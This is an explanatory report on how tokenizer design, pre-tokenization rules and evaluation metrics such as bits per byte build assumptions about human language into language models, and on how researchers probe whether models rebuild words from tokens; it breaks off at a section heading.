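# Human linguistic priors in language model design and their effect on learned concepts

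## What counts as a linguistic prior, and what counts as a model's concept

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Its designers do not write grammar rules or word meanings into it, but before training they choose the units that text is divided into, how the network will tell one position from another, and which documents it will see. These choices carry assumptions about human language, often about written English in particular, and those assumptions may affect the concepts the network learns.

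### From a sentence to a prediction

Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. Nearly every web page uses the same scheme, UTF-8, which gives each character between one and four bytes. Unaccented English letters, digits, the space and common punctuation get one byte each, because UTF-8 keeps the values of an older American standard, ASCII. A Chinese character usually gets three. The sentence "I drink tea." therefore has twelve characters and twelve bytes, while its Chinese counterpart, "我喝茶。", has four characters and happens to have twelve bytes too. The letter "t" is 116, the space is 32, and 茶 ("tea") is the sequence 232, 140, 182.

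A program called the tokenizer then groups the bytes into tokens, the units that the model reads and writes. The tokens come from a fixed list, the vocabulary, which commonly has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A typical tokenizer splits the English sentence into four tokens: "I", " drink", " tea" and ".", with each space attached to the word after it. Each entry in the vocabulary has a number that identifies its vector, a long list of values that training adjusts.

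The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Most current models are transformers, in which each layer has an attention step. In this step, every position takes a weighted average of information from itself and the positions before it, with weights that depend on how well the vectors match. The order of the vectors doesn't affect the average, so designers usually add a positional encoding, which indicates where each token is or how far apart two tokens are. Researchers call a token's vector at a given layer its hidden state.

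After the last layer, the model compares the hidden state *h* at the final position with an output vector *u* for every entry in the vocabulary, and turns the matches into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(u_v · h) / Σ_w exp(u_w · h)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. After "I drink", a trained model should give " tea" a high probability and " the" a lower one. Training repeatedly adjusts the values to make the token that actually came next more probable.

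A designer chooses the units, the vocabulary, the position signal and the training text, and these choices are partly connected. The usual algorithms fill the vocabulary with strings that are frequent in some sample of text, so the vocabulary depends on the sample. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, gives the example of the misspelling "teh", which is more likely to get its own token if the sample comes from the web than from edited prose. Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*, argue that tokenization is a core modelling decision for reasons like this, and that the common methods often fit linguistic structure badly.

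### Priors and biases

A linguistic prior is an assumption about human language that a design choice puts into a model before or during training. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the set of probabilities a learner assigns before seeing any evidence, and a tokenizer sets a prior in almost exactly this sense. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, one of which is " drink", gives that token a probability of 1 in 32,768. An untrained model that reads single bytes, and spreads its probability evenly over all 256, gives the same six-byte string a probability of 1 in 2^48, or about 1 in 281 trillion. Neither model has learned anything yet, so the higher probability comes from including " drink" in the vocabulary.

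Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, measured this head start in bits per byte (BPB), a model's total prediction loss on a text, in bits, divided by the text's length in bytes. For an untrained, evenly spread model the formula is short:

BPB = (tokens per byte) × log₂(vocabulary size)

With four tokens at 15 bits each, "I drink tea." takes 60 bits, or 5 per byte. A byte vocabulary uses 8 bits per byte for any text. If the large vocabulary has no entries for Chinese, the Chinese sentence is split into twelve single-byte tokens and takes 180 bits, or 15 per byte, which is worse than having no learned vocabulary. On real corpora, with a tokenizer built for each, Schaeffer and Koyejo found the lowest untrained score near 24,000 entries for English web text, at 504 for Hindi and at 117,000 for Russian. For Chinese they found no minimum up to about a million.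 A default vocabulary size that seems neutral therefore suits some languages' writing better than others before learning begins.

An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to favour some generalisations over others that fit its data equally well. It may or may not come from a linguistic prior, which is something a designer puts in. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) deliberately used a prior to create an inductive bias. They defined a probability distribution over artificial languages that gave higher probability to those with short descriptions, sampled many languages from it, and tuned a network's starting weights until it could learn a new one quickly. On 56 held-out languages, the network came close to the data efficiency of a symbolic Bayesian learner. An identical network without this tuning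 needed roughly ten times as many examples as the Bayesian learner to reach a given level of performance.

Most priors in working models are less deliberate. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, changed only two nonlinear functions that the transformer applies to its intermediate values, and tuned their 128 numbers to one kind of data at a time. Functions tuned on mathematics questions did worse than the standard ones on prose and code. Functions tuned on text split into single characters did not transfer at all to other language datasets, so the best bias seems to depend on the units a model reads. The study used small models (40 to 120 million parameters) and scored them on prediction rather than on any later task. Still, the result makes it hard to regard a standard transformer as a neutral learner.

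Biases of this sort are mostly soft. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, a defence of language models as objects of linguistic study, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) compare the biases of large networks to Bayesian priors that make some hypotheses likelier without excluding the rest. They add that a bias can be aligned with language without being about language. For example, a preference for relating nearby things helps with sentences and with much else. A tokenizer constrains a model's units rigidly but its concepts only softly. A model with "dogs" as a single token receives no separate "s", but it can still learn from context that "dogs" relates to "dog" as "cats" does to "cat".

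### Where a concept can come from

In this report, a concept is a distinction that a model represents and uses, as shown by its internal states or its behaviour. It may come from the model's design, from the habits of human writing, or from the world that the writing describes.

The word "tea" can illustrate all of these. Many vocabularies list " tea" with a leading space and "tea" without one as unrelated entries, and any distinction a model draws between them comes from the tokenizer. The French word for tea is masculine, which is a fact about how people speak and write that no one could learn from tea itself. Any learner with access to tea could find out that it is a liquid and cools if left standing.

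But a text-trained model has no such access, so text and world are hard to separate. Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024), in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer*, stress that the model receives only one-dimensional sequences of symbols, so whatever it knows must have come from patterns in which tokens occur together. They connect this with the distributional hypothesis in linguistics, that words occurring in similar contexts have similar meanings. It doesn't follow that the model can represent only strings. Futrell and Mahowald answer that inference by pointing out that people learn language from sound but can represent more than acoustic patterns.

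Experiments can partly separate how much a concept depends on the model's design, the training text, and the world. If a concept disappears when researchers change the tokenizer but keep the text, it depended on the design. Changing the text while keeping the design shows what the text contributed. A concept that survives both changes, and also appears in learners trained on other material such as images, may come from the world. The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that many such concepts exist. Survival across designs is weak evidence when the designs share an assumption, as most tokenizers do about spaces.

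Spaces between words are a human convention that came fairly late to the Latin alphabet. Most classical Latin texts ran their words together. Irish monks began to separate them in the late seventh century, and the practice was standard in northern Europe by the eleventh. Chinese is still written without spaces, so the reader has to work out where words end. For example, 美国会不同意 can mean that the United States will not agree or that the US Congress does not agree, depending on where the reader divides it. A model that read raw bytes would encounter the space (byte 32) constantly in English text and could learn that it marks a boundary. Most tokenizers also enforce this boundary through pre-tokenization, a step before the vocabulary is built that splits text at spaces and punctuation and allows no token to cross the splits.

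If a model trained on English treats the word as a basic unit, it may have learned to do so from the text, from a tokenizer that keeps tokens from crossing spaces, or from both. Observing the finished model cannot distinguish these explanations, but removing the tokenizer's rule can help. SuperBPE, for example, lets tokens cross spaces once the vocabulary has reached a set size. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared its released version with an ordinary tokenizer of the same size, 200,000 entries, and found a gap of 0.88 bits per byte on English between untrained models. This shows that the rule changes what the model starts with, but a score for untrained models cannot show whether the rule changes the concepts the model ends up with.

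### How researchers detect a concept

The easiest test for a concept such as the plural is a probe, a small classifier that a researcher fits to a model's hidden states. A linear probe computes g(*Wh* + *b*) from a hidden state *h*, and the researcher adjusts *W* and *b* until the output matches labels such as "singular" and "plural". If the probe also works on new nouns, the hidden states contain information about whether a noun is plural, in a form that a linear classifier can use.

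*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives two other explanations for a high score. The probe may have learned the task from the labels, or the information may be present but unused by the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a control for the first possibility, in which researchers give the words random labels, train the same probe on them, and subtract that accuracy from the real one. A large difference suggests that the probe's accuracy comes from the hidden states rather than from its own capacity. Even then, the probe may be detecting something closely related to the intended concept. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) warns that a probe for grammatical category may succeed by recognising individual words. This is a serious concern here because the tokenizer directly supplies each token's identity.

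Unused information turns out to be common. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), models encoded properties that their task did not require. To test for use, researchers intervene. They can delete the probe's direction *w* from a hidden state,

h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w,

or add a multiple of a direction, and watch whether the output changes. If deleting the plural direction makes a model write "the dogs is", the model had been using it.

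Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how much the information a probe can read from a model differs from the information the model uses. They ranked the internal features of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, by how closely they aligned with a probe for truth and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to them. The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common. Deleting 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers, compared with 6% for 16 that ranked high only on the probe list and 1% for 16 random features. The study covered one concept in one model, but *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports similar evidence from two model families, where the circuits that encoded a concept did not overlap causally with those that generated text.

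Interventions can also mislead. A model may hold two copies of the same information, and *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) shows that deleting the copy the probe found can leave the output unchanged while the model relies on the other. An unchanged output therefore doesn't prove that a concept is unused. Pushing along a vector can mislead in the opposite way, because it may disturb several things at once.

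Both methods need a researcher who already knows what to look for, and researchers tend to look for human concepts. Sparse autoencoders avoid part of this problem by learning without labels. They approximate each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, and the researcher then inspects what activates each direction. But the resulting features are less reliable than they appear. Barez and colleagues report that retraining the autoencoder from a different random start often reproduces fewer than half of them. Some features also have odd gaps. For example, a feature for "starts with S" may fail to activate on "short" because a feature for that word has absorbed it. And a larger autoencoder may split a meaning into features that each respond to only one token, and so represent vocabulary items rather than concepts.

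Finally, researchers can compare similarity judgements. They ask people how alike "tea" and "coffee" are, or which of three words is the odd one out, and check the answers against the model's answers or the distances between its hidden states. This method compares models with people most directly but provides the least evidence about mechanism. A model can agree with people about common nouns and disagree everywhere else, and its stated ratings may repeat what people have written on the subject.

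### Natural, human-aligned, and blind

Researchers sometimes call a concept "natural" to a model, which can mean at least three things: that the model learns it early or from few examples, that it takes few tokens or bits to express, or that the model uses it in its computation.

How briefly a tokenizer encodes a word, how easily a model learns it, and how the model uses it are separate questions. "Teh" and "the" may each take one token, though no thought depends on the difference between them. Giving "dogs" its own token shortens its encoding but makes the plural ending harder to detect. Schaeffer and Koyejo tested whether, among models with the same layers and training documents but 85 different tokenizers, those that encoded a benchmark's text in fewer bits also scored better on it. The correlation between bits and score was +0.02 for a test of grammaticality. For school mathematics it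 was −0.30, which is in the expected direction but weak. According to Barez and colleagues, corpus frequency largely predicts the order in which models acquire words, whereas for children the order also depends on how concrete and how long a word is. A word that is easy for a model to learn therefore need not be easy for a child, though both may end up using it in much the same way.

A concept is human-aligned if it groups things roughly as people do and supports similar inferences. "Aligned" here does not refer to good values or obedience. Alignment is a matter of degree, and it depends on which people are used for comparison, since speakers of different languages do not always group things the same way.

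A blind spot is a distinction that matters for a task but that a design choice makes hard, though not necessarily impossible, for the model to represent or use. Zimmerman and colleagues note that a text-only model cannot perceive the shape of the letter "c", but that it can be told that "c" is round with a segment missing on the right, and for some tasks that description is enough. A model can also have a blind spot without departing from human concepts. People miss many patterns in DNA, and a model whose design is based on human reading could miss them too.

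We can ask two questions about each of the choices above. Does it change the concepts that the model forms, or only how quickly and with how much computation it forms them? If it changes the concepts, does it make them more or less like human ones? Answering the first question convincingly requires models that differ in only one choice, which is difficult to arrange. In the set of 85 models, the number of parameters varied with the tokenizer, from 0.98 to 1.60 billion, as did the number of training tokens, from 9.0 to 10.5 billion. Answering the second question also requires a human standard, and a linguistic prior does not guarantee that a model's concepts will move closer to it. For example, a rule based on English spelling can make a model's units more like an English reader's words but less like those of someone who reads Chinese.

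## How a tokenizer chooses the units of text

Most current language models use a vocabulary built with byte-pair encoding (BPE), a file-compression method that Philip Gage published in 1994. BPE builds longer units by repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it for translation systems, which then used a fixed list of 30,000 to 50,000 words and had no good way to handle any others. Their motive was linguistic, since 56 of the 100 rare words they examined in German text were compounds and 21 were names, and a translator can often work out such words from their parts. But BPE has no information about compounds or names and chooses which units to merge only by counting pairs.

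### Byte-pair encoding on a corpus of four words

Sennrich and colleagues illustrate BPE with a corpus in which "low" occurs five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. BPE starts by splitting each word into single characters and adding a mark, "·", at the end, so "low" is four units long (l, o, w, ·) and the whole corpus is 95 units long.

The pair "e s" occurs nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". The pairs "s t" and "t ·" occur nine times too, and the code settles ties by taking the pair it reached first, so "es" becomes a new unit. The algorithm then counts again with the new unit in place. Ten merges go as follows:

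| Merge | Pair joined | Occurrences | Corpus length afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | 86 |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | 77 |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | 68 |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | 61 |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | 54 |
| 6 | n + e | 6 | 48 |
| 7 | ne + w | 6 | 42 |
| 8 | new + est· | 6 | 36 |
| 9 | low + · | 5 | 31 |
| 10 | w + i | 3 | 28 |

Each merge shortens the corpus by one token for every occurrence of the pair, so merging the most frequent pair shortens it the most at that step. The vocabulary grows from 11 entries (ten letters and the mark) to 21.

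The tokenizer splits a word that was not in the corpus by starting from its characters and applying the merges in order. It splits "lowest" into "low" and "est·", as a linguist would, but it also splits "west" into "w" and "est·", even though the "est" in "west" is not a superlative suffix.

The corpus words show the same mixture. "Widest" ends up as "wi", "d" and "est·", but merge 8 turned "newest" into a single token, so the two words no longer share a token for their common ending. If the designer had chosen seven merges instead of ten, both would end in "est·". The rule for ties also matters. Before merge 7, "ne w" and "w est·" both occur six times. If the code had merged the other pair, the vocabulary would contain "west·" instead of "new", and the corpus would still have a length of 36 after merge 8, so the two units are equally good for compression.

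Tokenizers in practical use run this procedure for tens of thousands of merges. Many start from bytes instead of characters so they can encode any text, and attach the space to the front of a word instead of marking its end. Some of the resulting entries are intermediate steps that no longer appear in the tokenized text, such as Sennrich and colleagues' example "safeguar", which disappears once every instance has merged into "safeguard".

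### What pre-tokenization adds

BPE itself allows merges across spaces, but most tokenizers forbid them, and this restriction is perhaps their strongest linguistic prior. Sennrich and colleagues originally ruled out such merges to save computing time, since the algorithm can then run on a list of distinct words with their counts instead of on running text.

Designers have since added more pre-tokenization rules, which they choose themselves rather than derive from frequency counts. *TokSuite* explains that "New York" cannot become a token in most vocabularies, however often it occurs. GPT-2's rules split "we'll" into "we" and "'ll", while those of BLOOM, a multilingual model, allow it to stay whole. Other rules split numbers into single digits or groups of three, depending on the tokenizer.

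Rules that split text at spaces have much less effect in Chinese and Japanese, which don't put spaces between words. A tokenizer for these languages learns from almost unsegmented sentences, as Kudo notes in *Subword Regularization* (2018). A frequent Chinese phrase can therefore become one token, which splitting at spaces prevents in English.

The rule about spaces also reduces compression more than BPE's failure to look ahead does. Pickled ML's *Finding Optimal Tokenizers* (2026) describes a method that could compute the best possible vocabulary in some settings, and reports that the best existing methods were often within 1% of it. That calculation kept the pre-tokenizer in place. Schaeffer and Koyejo found a gap of 0.88 bits per byte between ordinary BPE and SuperBPE. At about 17.6 bits per token, that is one token for every 20 bytes of English. English tokens usually average four or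 five bytes, so lifting the rule reduces the number of tokens by between a fifth and a quarter.

### Starting large and pruning

Kudo proposed the main alternative to BPE, the Unigram method, which works in the opposite direction. It starts with far more candidates than it needs, typically all single characters and the most frequent longer strings, and gives each a probability. The probability of a split is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

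P(x₁, …, x_M) = p(x₁) × … × p(x_M)

Suppose a unigram tokenizer gives "low" a probability of 0.05, "est" 0.04, and "lo" and "west" 0.01 each. Splitting "lowest" into "low" and "est" then has a probability of 0.002, and splitting it into "lo" and "west" has a probability of 0.0001, so the tokenizer chooses the first split. Unlike BPE, which gives one split and no probabilities, a unigram tokenizer can rank several splits. Kudo wanted this in order to train a model on the same word divided in different ways.

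To shrink the vocabulary, the method adjusts the probabilities to fit the corpus, estimates how much worse the fit would become without each token, and drops the least useful fifth or so. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the desired size, and always keeps the single characters. Yavuz, Meister and Pimentel (2026), in *Objective vs. Search*, derive an approximate cost for removing a token that occurs *n* times:

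cost ≈ n × log₂(p(token) / p(best replacement split))

If "lowest" occurs 100 times and has probability 0.004 as a single token and 0.002 as "low" plus "est", removing it makes the encoded text 100 bits longer. If the two probabilities were equal, removing it would add no bits. This method therefore keeps tokens that are both frequent and more common than their parts would predict, whereas BPE uses frequency alone.

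Both methods compress text, but BPE reduces the number of tokens, while Unigram reduces the total length of a code in which a token of probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. Yavuz and colleagues noticed that the methods differ both in what they minimise and in whether they build a vocabulary up or prune it down. They added the two missing combinations and trained language models with all four. Building up gave lower bits per byte in nearly all settings, whichever quantity the method minimised. No choice was consistently better on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical English sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

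### Which parts are assumptions about language

Merging and pruning would work on any sequence of symbols, and neither refers to words, grammar or meaning. But pre-tokenization assumes that spaces and punctuation mark the edges of useful units, and giving frequent strings their own entries assumes that frequency is a good guide to what a model should treat as one unit. In the small corpus, "est·" supports the second assumption and the split of "west" counts against it.

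The procedure also relies on the tokenizer's training text resembling what the model will process later. The tokenizer of T5, an early Google model, cannot represent curly brackets, and *TokSuite* notes that this makes T5 poorly suited to many programming languages. Developers also often reuse tokenizers. Meta's OPT models, for example, use GPT-2's tokenizer, whose units reflect what was common in the text OpenAI used to build it.

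### Do tokens that match morphemes make better models?

A morpheme is the smallest meaningful part of a word, such as "book" or "-s" in "books". A tokenizer that cuts "books" between these two morphemes lets the model reuse what it has learned about "book", while a cut into "boo" and "ks" does not. This seems to be a reason for tokenizers to cut at morphemes, and many papers report that doing so helps, though others find no benefit.

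Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor (2025), in *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages*, tested the idea on the widest range of languages. They compared words from collections of annotated sentences with their dictionary forms to find the true boundaries. Comparing "launched" with "launch", for example, gives a boundary before "-ed". They scored tokenizers by recall, the share of true boundaries that the tokenizer finds, and precision, the share of the tokenizer's boundaries that are true. Splitting "books" into "boo", "k" and "s" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/2.

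They compared these scores with the results of existing models from five families on seven tasks, allowing for model size and for each language's share of the training data. The relation was slightly negative. R², the share of variance explained, was 0.024 for recall and 0.005 for precision.

In *Rethinking Tokenization for Rich Morphology*, Vemula, Sharma and Krishnamurthy (2025) trained 72 small models from scratch in Telugu, Hindi and English, varying only the tokenizer. Telugu builds long words out of many suffixes, so if alignment between tokens and morphemes matters, it should matter there. Across 18 Telugu tokenizers, the rank correlation between recall and average score was 0.49. After controlling for the tokenization algorithm, they found that alignment still predicted scores on tasks about sentence structure, such as part-of-speech tagging, but not on the other tasks.

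The choice of algorithm had a much larger effect. With about 50,000 entries, the average Telugu scores were:

| Tokenizer | Plain | After automatic splitting into morpheme-like pieces |
|---|---|---|
| BPE | 65.8 | 67.3 |
| Unigram | 77.3 | 75.6 |

Splitting words first raised BPE's score by 1.5 points and lowered Unigram's by 1.7, while changing from plain BPE to plain Unigram raised the score by 11.5. Unigram's large advantage may be specific to this setting. Plain BPE scored barely higher than a tokenizer that used single characters (65.7), although it has done better elsewhere. Kudo had found BPE and Unigram almost equal in translation when training used one split per word, and Yavuz and colleagues found BPE ahead on bits per byte. The Telugu models were also tiny, with 8.5 million parameters outside the vocabulary, and they filled in missing words instead of continuing a text.

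Differences in design could explain much of the disagreement between the two alignment studies. Vemula and colleagues held the training text and the network fixed, so differences in score came from the tokenizer. Arnett and colleagues compared finished models across languages, where much else varies. Their recall measure is also higher for tokenizers that cut words into very small pieces. A tokenizer that cuts a word into letters cuts at every morpheme boundary, and the Llama tokenizers cut some non-Latin scripts into pieces smaller than a character. Llama 2 accordingly had the highest recall of the five tokenizers, 0.56, with a precision of only 0.13. If models also do worse in the languages that their tokenizers cut most finely, high recall will go with low scores even if real alignment with morphemes helps. Consistent with this explanation, the relation between alignment and scores was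 weaker when alignment was measured by precision, which penalises extra cuts.

The choice of words and tasks also matters. Arnett and colleagues' method needs words that divide cleanly into a stem and endings. This excluded Arabic and Hebrew, where changes inside the stem carry much of the grammar, and Chinese and Vietnamese, which have few endings. Their tasks ranged from grammar to reasoning, whereas the benefit in Telugu was confined to structure. The benefit was narrower still in *Preserving Morphemes* (2026), a study of Nepali using small models of 17 million parameters. Tokens that followed Nepali grammar improved one kind of result on later tasks, the recognition of names that had not appeared in training. An average over many benchmarks would hide such a benefit. Alignment probably helps when a model has to interpret an unfamiliar form, but there is little reason to expect it to improve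 a model overall.

### Matched models

The cleanest way to isolate a tokenizer's effect is to train the same model several times, changing only the tokenizer. *TokSuite* did this with 14 existing tokenizers, including those of GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and ByT5, which reads raw bytes. The models had the same architecture, with about a billion parameters outside the vocabulary, and any token that two tokenizers shared started with the same vector in both models. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi.

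The same number of training tokens amounted to about 100 gigabytes of text for the byte-level model and about 471 for the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer. A check on four models trained on equal amounts of text suggested that this difference affected ordinary accuracy but not the main results, which concerned robustness.

To measure robustness, the researchers chose simple questions that most of the models answered correctly, such as completing "The capital of France is". Native speakers then altered the questions in realistic ways, with typing errors, missing accents, a foreign keyboard or unusual formatting. The score is the share of its original accuracy that a model loses:

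drop = (original accuracy − accuracy after the change) / original accuracy

The average drop was 0.24, with individual tokenizers ranging from 0.17 to 0.27. TokenMonster had the smallest drop, though its vocabulary has only 32,000 entries and was learned from English alone. It unifies variants such as "hello" with and without a leading space, so the model sees the same word in fewer forms. The researchers suggest that this consistency explains its robustness, though its accuracy on the unaltered questions was lower. The byte-level model was also robust to spelling errors, which change only a byte or two of the sequence.

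With a subword tokenizer, a small error in the text can change every token nearby. When a misplaced space turned the Turkish "gün sayısı" ("number of days") into "güns ayısı", Llama 3.2's tokenizer split it into "gü", "ns", "ay" (the Turkish word for "moon") and "ısı".

Decorative Unicode characters caused the largest average drop, 0.53. The drop was only 0.11 for the tokenizer of XGLM, a multilingual model, because it first converts these characters to plain ones. This conversion also makes it unable to reproduce the decorative characters.

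Increasing model size helped little, as models with 300 million, one billion and seven billion parameters and the same tokenizer had drops of 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22. This is good evidence that tokenizers affect behaviour in ways that persist in larger models. But existing tokenizers differ in algorithm, vocabulary size, pre-tokenization and training text all at once, so *TokSuite* cannot establish which of these causes a given difference.

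In *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026) looked for the tokenizer feature responsible for differences in performance. They combined these 14 models with two other sets, for a total of 159 models in nine languages. They then measured 29 properties of the tokenizers, including compression, evenness of token use and alignment with morphemes. The tokenizer clearly affected performance. In the *TokSuite* set, the best and worst models differed by 4.5 percentage points on average, and by up to 46 on a single benchmark.

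None of the 29 properties reliably predicted which tokenizer would do better. Nineteen had a statistically significant correlation with scores overall, but the strongest correlation was only 0.27. Almost every property had a correlation above 0.5 with some task and a moderate negative correlation with another. No pair of properties explained more than 9% of the variance.

One of the properties is especially relevant to human-like units because it is high when the characters inside a token strongly predict one another and the characters on either side are hard to predict, as expected of a real word or morpheme. Among the *TokSuite* models, its correlation with English performance was −0.85, so models whose tokenizers had less natural-looking units tended to perform better. Among the models that Lopardo and colleagues trained themselves, the correlation changed sign between languages and was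 not significant in any of them. This pattern also helps to explain why the literature on morphemes is so divided. A study of one language, one set of models and a few tasks will often find a significant correlation that the next study often fails to reproduce.

### Why bits per byte is not neutral

Many tokenizer studies do not use task scores at all. They measure how well models predict text, which is cheaper and less noisy. Loss per token is no use for this, because different tokenizers cut the same text into different numbers of tokens. An untrained model with *V* entries loses log₂ *V* bits per token, so the smallest vocabulary would look best before any training. Researchers therefore use bits per byte:

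BPB = (tokens / bytes) × (bits of loss / tokens) = tokens per byte × bits per token

The number of tokens cancels, and the number of bytes depends only on the text. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) calls the measure tokenizer-agnostic for this reason, as does *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), which covers 31 languages.

Schaeffer and Koyejo applied to bits per byte the same test that rules out loss per token. Untrained models have learned nothing, so a neutral measure should give them equal scores whatever their vocabulary size. Bits per byte gives them different scores, with the lowest for English at a vocabulary of about 24,000 entries. A larger vocabulary divides text into fewer tokens, but each token takes more bits, and the two effects do not cancel.

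If a vocabulary held no information about the text, the extra bits needed to identify each token would cancel the savings from using fewer tokens. A tokenizer that cuts text into blocks of *k* bytes has 256^k possible tokens, so identifying each one takes 8*k* bits, which is 8 bits per byte for every *k*. A BPE vocabulary's saving relative to this baseline is therefore its linguistic prior, measured in bits.

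This may matter because a lower BPB did not reliably mean a better model. BPB correlated only weakly with task scores in the 85 trained models from Meister that Schaeffer and Koyejo compared. The correlation was +0.02 for grammaticality (BLiMP), with a 95% interval from −0.27 to +0.31, and −0.30 for school mathematics (GSM8K), which accounts for less than a tenth of the variance. Noise explains part of this, since changing the tokenizer moved scores only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much as repeating a run did, but BLiMP had the weakest correlation despite having the least noise.

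A tokenizer can change the probability a model gives to the correct answer of a multiple-choice question without changing which answer the model picks. Suppose the options are "safety goggles", "breathing mask", "rubber gloves" and "lead apron", and "breathing mask" is correct. A model gives the correct string a probability of 1/256 and the other three a combined probability of 1/256. The negative log probability of the correct answer is then 8 bits. Of these, 7 arise because the model gave most of its probability to strings that are not options, and 1 comes from choosing among the options. With another tokenizer, both probabilities might be 1/64. The total falls to 6 bits, but choosing among the options still accounts for 1 bit, and the model picks the same answer. Schaeffer and Koyejo measured these two parts in 49 released models on four benchmarks, with two ways of scoring each. In all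 sixteen comparisons, most of the difference between tokenizers was in the first part, which does not affect accuracy.

They also prove that no better measure can avoid the problem entirely. One would like a measure to have these properties:

- With the tokenizer fixed, only the true distribution of text gets the best expected score.
- Two models that give every text the same probability get the same score, however they split it.
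- Untrained models get the same score under every tokenizer.

Schaeffer and Koyejo call the result a trilemma because no measure can have all three properties when the untrained models make different predictions. Suppose two such models, A and B, have different tokenizers, and A's predictions match the true distribution of the text. A third model with A's tokenizer could in principle copy B's predictions exactly. If only the true distribution earns the best score, A scores better than the copy. If equal predictions earn equal scores, the copy scores the same as B. A therefore scores better than B, so the untrained models do not tie.

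BPB does not score all untrained models equally. A common alternative compares each token's probability with that token's overall frequency, but it can give different scores to models that make the same predictions. The choice of metric can change which vocabulary size looks best. On one published set of models, bits per character, which is equivalent to BPB on a fixed text, favoured the largest vocabulary, about 96,000 entries, at every model size. The alternative favoured vocabularies between about 10,000 and 48,000.

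A comparison in BPB therefore shows which combination of tokenizer and model encodes a text in fewer bits, but is by itself weak evidence of which model has learned more. Meister found that some properties of a tokenizer predict BPB with a rank correlation of up to 0.80, but these properties may partly predict the head start. Subtracting each tokenizer's untrained score shows how much training improved the model's score, and can help or hurt a tokenizer in the comparison. SuperBPE would lose its 0.88-bit advantage. The Nepali tokenizer in *Preserving Morphemes* would gain, because it used 16% more tokens per word than plain BPE and, with a vocabulary of equal size, would have started about 16% behind. After equal numbers of training steps it was 0.9 to 1.6% ahead.

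## Whether models keep the tokenizer's units or rebuild words

A tokenizer may cut "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", though only "un" means anything by itself. The model receives a separate vector for each piece. On one view, its early layers merge the pieces into a representation of the whole word, and the tokenizer's cuts then stop mattering. On the opposing view, the cuts have a lasting effect on how the model represents meaning, so it represents words as more similar if they happen to share a token.

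The disagreement matters most for languages other than English. In *How Much Semantic Information is Available in Large Language Model Tokens?*, Haslett and Cai (2025) ran common words from 41 languages through the tokenizers of GPT-2, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. About a third of the English words took more than one token, but in every other language most words did.

### How a model can rebuild a word

Researchers call this merging of tokens into words detokenization. It uses both the attention step of a transformer layer and the feed-forward step, which then transforms the hidden state at each position separately. Attention brings in nothing from later positions, so the last token of a word is the first position where information about all its tokens can be combined.

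Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, gave an early and detailed account of the process. For "unhappiness" it goes as follows:

1. The model starts with separate vectors for "un", "h" and "appiness".
2. In the first two or three layers, attention carries information about "un" and "h" to the position of "appiness".
3. In the next few layers, feed-forward steps add a vector for the whole word at that position.
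4. This vector comes to dominate the hidden state there, and later layers can use it much as they use a word that has its own token.

They call the set of words a model can retrieve this way its inner lexicon, and argue that this lexicon is larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary.

Most of their evidence comes from Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers. They first tested whether its hidden states distinguish real words from nonwords made by shuffling the pieces of real words. A simple classifier was right 89% of the time when given the last token's hidden state at layer 13, but only 61% of the time when given the second-to-last token's, so it seems to have relied on the word being complete.

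Kaplan and colleagues took words that have their own tokens and split them into pieces, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts", to find out which word the hidden state of the final piece represents. They used a version of the logit lens, which reads a middle layer's hidden state by converting it directly into tokens. The logit lens usually compares the hidden state with the model's output vectors, but they compared it with the input vectors because they wanted the current word, not a prediction of the next one. At layer 15, the closest input vector was that of the original word in more than 80% of cases. When they added a typo instead of splitting the word, the figure was about 40%.

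This method cannot work for words that lack a token of their own, since the vocabulary has no vector to compare them with. Kaplan and colleagues tested these words with a prompt that asked the model to repeat a word twice, inserting the hidden state of the word's last token where the word would normally go. The model wrote out the correct word in up to 64% of cases when the hidden state came from layers 5 to 7, and it succeeded on 77% of words from at least one layer. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the inner lexicon may not contain the other 23%. But the test also requires the model to write out a word from a kind of vector that it never received as input during training, so a failure doesn't prove that the word was missing.

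They also checked whether the model uses the rebuilt word. They asked Llama 2 for the capitals of countries whose names they had cut in two, and deleted the feed-forward outputs that matched the whole name. These outputs occurred in about 5% of layers. Accuracy fell from 88% to 41%, compared with 74% when they deleted the same number of outputs at random.

### What passes between the pieces

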